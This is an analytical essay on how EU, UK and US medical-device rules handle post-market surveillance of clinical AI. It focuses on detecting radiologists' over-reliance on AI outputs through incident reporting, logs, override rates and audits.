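Article 83 of the European Union's MDR requires the manufacturer of every device to run a post-market surveillance system. The system must be proportionate to the device's risk class and suited to "actively and systematically" gathering data on the device's quality, performance and safety, so the manufacturer cannot just wait for complaints. The manufacturer must use the data to update the risk file, the clinical evaluation and the instructions, and to find ways to make the device easier to use correctly.

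Article 84 requires the manufacturer to base its surveillance on a written plan. Annex III lists what the plan must cover, including complaints, user feedback, published research and information on similar products. The plan must also contain indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk, but the manufacturer chooses them. If the maker of a chest X-ray program assumed that radiologists would catch nine out of ten of the program's misses, it could make that catch rate an indicator and investigate if the rate fell below eight out of ten, while another company could choose to track only software crashes and complaints.

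The plan must include post-market clinical follow-up unless the manufacturer justifies leaving it out. In this follow-up, the manufacturer collects clinical data from patients on whom doctors use the certified device. One aim is to identify systematic misuse. If radiologists were supposed to read each X-ray before looking at the program's boxes but routinely looked at the boxes first, a good follow-up study would detect this.

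The manufacturer then summarises its findings in a post-market surveillance report for Class I devices (Article 85) or a periodic safety update report for higher classes (Article 86).

| Class | Minimum frequency | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|
| I | When necessary | The national authority, on request |
| IIa | Every two years | The notified body, and the national authority on request |
| IIb | Every year | The notified body, and the national authority on request |
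| III | Every year | The notified body, which must review it, and the national authority |

A periodic safety update report must include the conclusions on benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device. It does not have to include how often users overrule the device. Hospitals have no general right to see the report, although a buyer could ask for it in the contract.

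Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it anyway. Manufacturers must also report field safety corrective actions, such as recalls or urgent software fixes, that are taken to prevent or reduce the risk of serious incidents.

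Article 88 requires the manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. To detect an increase, the manufacturer needs to have set an expected frequency beforehand. For example, if it never estimated how often radiologists would accept a wrong output, it cannot tell that they have begun to do so more often.

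### Whether over-reliance counts as an incident

The reporting duties apply only to "incidents", which Article 2 of the MDR defines as any of the following:

- a malfunction, or a deterioration in the device's characteristics or performance, including "use-error due to ergonomic features"
- an inadequacy in the information that the manufacturer supplies
- an undesirable side-effect

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. "Indirectly" matters for clinical decision support because such software usually harms patients only through a clinician's decision. A radiologist's signature on the radiology report therefore does not excuse the manufacturer from reporting the incident.

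But the event must first be an incident, and over-reliance fits the definition only in some circumstances.

| Why the radiologist accepted a wrong "no findings" result | Is it an incident? |
|---|---|
| An update had made the program miss more tumours than before | Yes, as a deterioration in performance |
| A green banner looked like an all-clear | Probably, as a use error due to ergonomic features |
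| The instructions did not mention that the program often misses tumours behind the heart | Probably, as inadequate information |
| The hospital allowed ten seconds per image | Probably not, since workload is not a feature of the device |
| The program missed the tumour at its stated error rate, and the radiologist had stopped checking after two years of good results | Unclear |

The last row describes the most typical form of automation bias. Nothing has malfunctioned, the instructions were accurate and the screen may be well designed. A patient's lawyer could argue that a screen has an ergonomic defect if it shows the same blank result thousands of times without prompting a second look. The manufacturer could reply that this would make every lapse of attention a product fault. The manufacturer's argument fits the definition somewhat better, because the definition links use error to features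 of the device and does not mention habits that develop over time.

A manufacturer might also try to use the exception in Article 87 for expected side-effects, but its argument would be weak. According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a manufacturer need not report these side-effects individually if it documents them clearly in the product information, quantifies them in the technical documentation and covers them through trend reporting. It could argue that a published miss rate meets these conditions, but a side-effect is usually something a device does to the patient's body, such as a skin reaction to an electrode, and an undetected tumour is not.

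US law is broader on this point. Its reporting rules cover deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and they expressly include user error, whether or not the error comes from the device's ergonomics. An American manufacturer that learned of a death after a radiologist trusted a blank screen would therefore find it harder to argue that the rules did not cover the event.

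### Why the reports seldom mention it

However over-reliance is defined, someone has to notice when it happens. Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray in March, the program marks nothing, and the radiologist signs a normal report. The following spring, the patient coughs blood and a scan shows lung cancer. A doctor looking back at the March X-ray can now see a faint nodule. The patient's record contains the radiologist's signed normal report, so the hospital treats the case as a radiologist's error.

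Unless the hospital stored the program's output, nobody can tell that the program also missed the nodule. Even if it did, the radiologist may not realise that the blank screen influenced them, as in the knee-scan study. The hospital may discuss the case at a meeting on missed diagnoses without anyone thinking of the software, and the manufacturer never hears about it.

Studies of reports to the FDA fit this explanation. In 2023, Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 safety events that manufacturers, hospitals and others had reported for machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the device accounted for 93% of the events, and the most common contributor was the data going into it, such as a poor image. Problems with how people used the device accounted for only 7%, but they were about four times as likely to have harmed someone.

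The 7% does not measure how common misuse is, because people report what they notice. Accepting a wrong answer feels like normal work, so it is less likely to be reported than a frozen screen. The higher rate of harm could have a similar explanation, since staff may report a use problem only after it has harmed a patient.

Reports can also be too vague to interpret. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to decide. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and found that nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. They concluded that the FDA's system is insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices. It collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which suits faults such as a broken pump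 better than a model that performs worse on one group of patients.

Recalls mainly reveal product faults, so they do not fill this gap. None of these figures shows that over-reliance is rare, because a database would contain few reports of it whether clinicians caught almost all of the errors or almost none.

Hospitals may not be checking for over-reliance once a system is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist for governing a system from design to maintenance.

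Yesil overstates the finding by concluding that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Researchers who write about a deployment may leave out routine arrangements such as a monthly audit, and doctors could have been checking individual outputs in all 12 projects. The finding is better evidence that researchers neglect the subject in published studies than that hospitals do nothing.

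### Logs and monitoring under the AI Act

The logs that the AI Act requires could fill some of these gaps. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record, throughout its lifetime, events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the manufacturer and the hospital. The MDCG expects logs to help manufacturers detect biases in the model that they missed before sale, such as worse performance for one group of patients.

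Article 12 lists what the log must record for remote biometric identification, including who verified each match. The Act has no such list for clinical AI. A manufacturer could argue that its log is sufficient if it records that the program analysed an image at 14:05 but omits the boxes it drew and what the radiologist did next. A hospital would need more information than this to study over-reliance.

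| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The program's version and its output for each image | Whether the program missed the tumour, and whether an update changed its behaviour |
| When the output appeared on the screen | Whether the radiologist could have seen it before reading the image |
| The radiologist's first reading, if the design asks for one | Whether the radiologist gave up a correct finding |
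| The signed report | Whether the radiologist accepted or overruled the output |
| The patient's later diagnosis | Whether the output was wrong |

The software can record the first three items by itself. The signed report and the later diagnosis are usually in other hospital systems, so someone has to link them to the log.

Manufacturers and hospitals must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a program that looks for lung cancer. The patient in the example above was diagnosed a year after the X-ray, and a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence by then. The words "appropriate to the system's purpose" support a longer period, and a manufacturer could recommend two or three years in its instructions. Data protection law limits how long a hospital may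 keep personal data, so the hospital would have to justify the longer period, but the need to investigate missed cancers is a good reason for it.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and to pass relevant information to the manufacturer. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the manufacturer and the authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer immediately, and then the authority. Because monitoring follows the instructions, a manufacturer that wants to know about over-reliance can use them to request figures on it. If the instructions mention only error messages and downtime, a hospital could comply without looking at how its radiologists respond to the output.

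The best legal argument for monitoring over-reliance is based on Article 72. It requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include effective human oversight under Article 14. A manufacturer that tracked only its model's accuracy would not know whether radiologists could still oversee it effectively.

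Article 72 of the AI Act does not spell out that monitoring should cover over-reliance. It provides that data "may be provided by deployers", which gives the manufacturer no general right to demand them. A manufacturer may build this monitoring into the surveillance system it already runs under the MDR. The Act originally provided for a template for the monitoring plan. The Commission's November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the template with guidance, which could recommend collecting data on clinicians' responses but would not be binding.

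The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will add little for medical devices. Article 73 generally requires manufacturers to report AI incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, but for medical devices paragraph 10 limits this duty to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, because the MDR already covers harm to health. If the X-ray program missed far more tumours in women than in men, the company might have to report possible discrimination under the AI Act. It would have to report a single missed tumour only under the MDR, and only if the miss met the MDR's definition of an incident.

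Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the rules on monitoring and serious incidents as in force with a grace period. They apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect on device makers until the other high-risk duties begin in August 2028.

### What an override rate can show

Many hospitals that want a simple measure of oversight will probably count overrides, cases where a clinician rejects the AI's output. The software can count them automatically, but the figure is easy to misread.

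Suppose that audits put the AI's error rate at 5% and that clinicians override 3% of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and clinicians override 30. Even if every override corrects an error, clinicians catch only 30 of the 50, or 60%. If overrides later fall to 1% while the error rate stays the same, clinicians catch at most 10 of the 50, or 20%.

These are upper limits. If 10 of the 30 overrides replaced a correct output with a wrong one, clinicians caught only 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%. If all 30 did, clinicians caught none and added 30 errors of their own.

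The same override rate can be excellent or alarming, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

| AI's error rate | Most errors clinicians can catch if they override 3% of outputs | Most errors they can catch if they override 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 100% | 33% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 7% | 43% | 14% |

A fall in overrides from 3% to 1% could mean that radiologists have stopped checking the AI's output, that an update cut the AI's errors from 3% to 1%, or that radiologists have learned not to overrule correct output. A manager who knows only the override rate cannot tell which. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because clinicians could meet it by rejecting a few outputs at random.

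The hospital therefore needs an audited error rate, and measuring it precisely takes a lot of work. If a senior radiologist audits 400 cases and finds that the AI was wrong in 20, the estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. If clinicians override the AI in 3% of cases, they might be catching all of its errors (if the true error rate is 3%) or at most 43% of them (if it is 7%). Narrowing the margin to plus or minus 1 point would take about 1,800 cases.

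A better use of the audit is to count directly how many of the AI's errors clinicians corrected. In the 400 audited cases, they might have corrected 12 of the 20 errors. That is also 60%, but it estimates the real catch rate rather than its upper limit. With only 20 errors, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The auditor should also read the images without seeing the AI's output or the original report, since automation bias can affect auditors too.

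Random audits have a more serious problem when the disease is rare. If five in every 1,000 X-rays show cancer, 400 random X-rays will contain about two cancers. A program that misses a third of cancers, like the one in the Japanese test, would on average miss less than one of them. Almost all the errors in the audit would be false alarms. Radiologists could therefore achieve a respectable override rate by correcting most of the false alarms, even if they overlooked every tumour that the program missed.

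To find the missed tumours, the hospital would have to start from patients diagnosed with lung cancer. For each one, staff could retrieve any X-rays from the previous two years and compare what the program marked with the signed report. A hospital with 100 cancers a year on its X-rays and a program that misses a third of them could find up to about 33 misses a year, enough to estimate a rough catch rate. It would still not hear about patients who moved away or died without a diagnosis, though a national cancer register could help with both.

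### The UK National Commission's plan

The UK intends to rely more on monitoring. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its final report on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that 65% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence wanted more post-market surveillance.

The Commission mainly criticises regulators for assessing AI devices once, before sale, although the devices and their surroundings change afterwards. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release for the report, compares one proposed remedy, "staged authorisation", to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals could use a promising new model early, under close supervision and with tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model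 had proved safe in practice. HTN adds that these hospitals would first have to show they were ready to use AI safely.

Staged authorisation would produce evidence from real patients, which tests before sale cannot provide. But much of that evidence would come from the clinicians who supervise the model, and automation bias could make them agree with it too often. Utah's acne pilot has the same weakness. The MHRA could reduce this risk by requiring blind audits during the supervised stage.

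The Commission also recommends:

- continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, with more regular reports on their performance
- a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks
- improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems with medicines and devices
- a public source of safety information on individual AI devices, including adverse incidents
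- guidance for manufacturers on human factors
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines

Fines could give companies a strong reason to monitor for over-reliance. A company that fails to look for it currently saves money and never learns of a problem that would reduce its sales. Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning describes the report as rebalancing evidence towards the period after sale (Flashman, 2026, in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*). If regulators accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards, they need a way to penalise companies that do not provide the later evidence.

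On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the regulator will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers can change AI devices after sale, and will consult in 2027 on which software counts as a device and which class it belongs in. A timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

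The MHRA has also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and healthcare organisations test new regulatory methods on real products. This phase focuses on monitoring products after they are sold, and the MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November. It would be a good place to test measures of over-reliance that existing rules leave out. For example, a trial could examine whether a hospital can collect a reliable catch rate without hiring more staff.

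The accepted recommendations still have to be carried out, and new powers to fine manufacturers would probably need legislation. The announcements also describe monitoring mainly as tracking device performance. If the MHRA asks only for the model's accuracy in its guidance, continuous monitoring could run for years without measuring whether clinicians catch the model's errors.

### What the FDA has asked

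In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a response when performance declines, and how clinicians' interaction with a device affects the results. The last question comes closer to addressing over-reliance than most regulators' documents on monitoring do. The request proposed no new duties.

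The American discussion paper of August 2026 on generative AI raises the possibility of accepting less certainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This resembles the UK's staged authorisation, but the British government has committed to a programme of reform, while the American paper is still only a set of questions. American manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Neither the request nor the discussion paper obliges them to measure how often clinicians accept wrong output.

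The FDA's caution is partly justified. It regulates far more AI devices than any hospital could audit, and nobody has yet shown which measure of clinicians' behaviour predicts harm to patients. If it required every company to report override rates, it would collect thousands of figures that mean little without audited error rates.

### Cost, data access and who should pay

Some supporters of more monitoring question whether hospitals can do it. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the research partner of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to implement and monitor AI at the necessary scale. The Commission's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* list hospitals' ability to monitor devices as one of the four main subjects discussed, along with access to data,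 clinicians' liability and AI sold directly to consumers.

At three minutes per X-ray, a radiologist needs 20 hours to reread 400 images for an audit and 90 hours to reread 1,800. Someone also has to retrieve the images and link them to the program's output. A large hospital could manage this for one product, but some hospitals use dozens, and radiologists can't report on new patients while they are auditing.

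Hospitals could share the auditing. If ten hospitals each audited 180 cases in the same way, together they would reach the 1,800 needed for the more precise error rate, and each would spend nine hours on it. The combined rate would be a good measure of the program as a whole, but it could obscure a department where exhausted radiologists accept almost all of the AI's findings. A sensible compromise would be to pool the audits of the AI's accuracy and have each hospital review its own missed cancers.

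Data access is harder to solve. The manufacturer has the legal duty to monitor its device, but the hospital holds the reports and later diagnoses that show whether the output was right. Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence cited fragmented data, limited access and the burden of compliance as obstacles, according to Patient Safety Learning. A patient may have an X-ray at one hospital and a cancer diagnosis at another that uses different software. Hospitals are also right to be careful about sending patient records to a company. They could often match the device's outputs to reports and diagnoses themselves and send the manufacturer only totals, such as 34 tumours missed by the software, of which radiologists found four.

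One argument for making the manufacturer pay is that it earns money from the device and already has the legal duty to monitor it. But a company that pays for an audit has little interest in a bad result, so it should not choose the cases or the auditor. Hospitals could require the supplier to fund audits through the purchase contract, which the Commission already wants hospitals and suppliers to use to divide their responsibilities. The supplier would presumably raise its price, so the health service would pay in the end. A fixed cost per product would also be harder for small companies to bear than for large ones. The MDR's principle that surveillance should be proportionate to risk allows less auditing for lower-risk products, so a program that measures bone age would need less than one that looks for cancer.

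Outside companies already offer monitoring. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said performance can change once systems are in routine use. Newton's Tree benefits if hospitals believe this, but the same concern recurs throughout the Commission's report.

Clinicians have reason to worry about this monitoring because the data that reveal over-reliance also show which radiologist accepted which wrong output. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, has warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI failures, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Radiologists who expect managers or lawyers to examine their override rates may overrule correct output to look vigilant, or avoid reporting cases in which the AI misled them. A hospital would probably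 get more accurate data if it analysed results by department and used individual figures only for feedback and training, except when a radiologist persistently signs reports without looking at the images.
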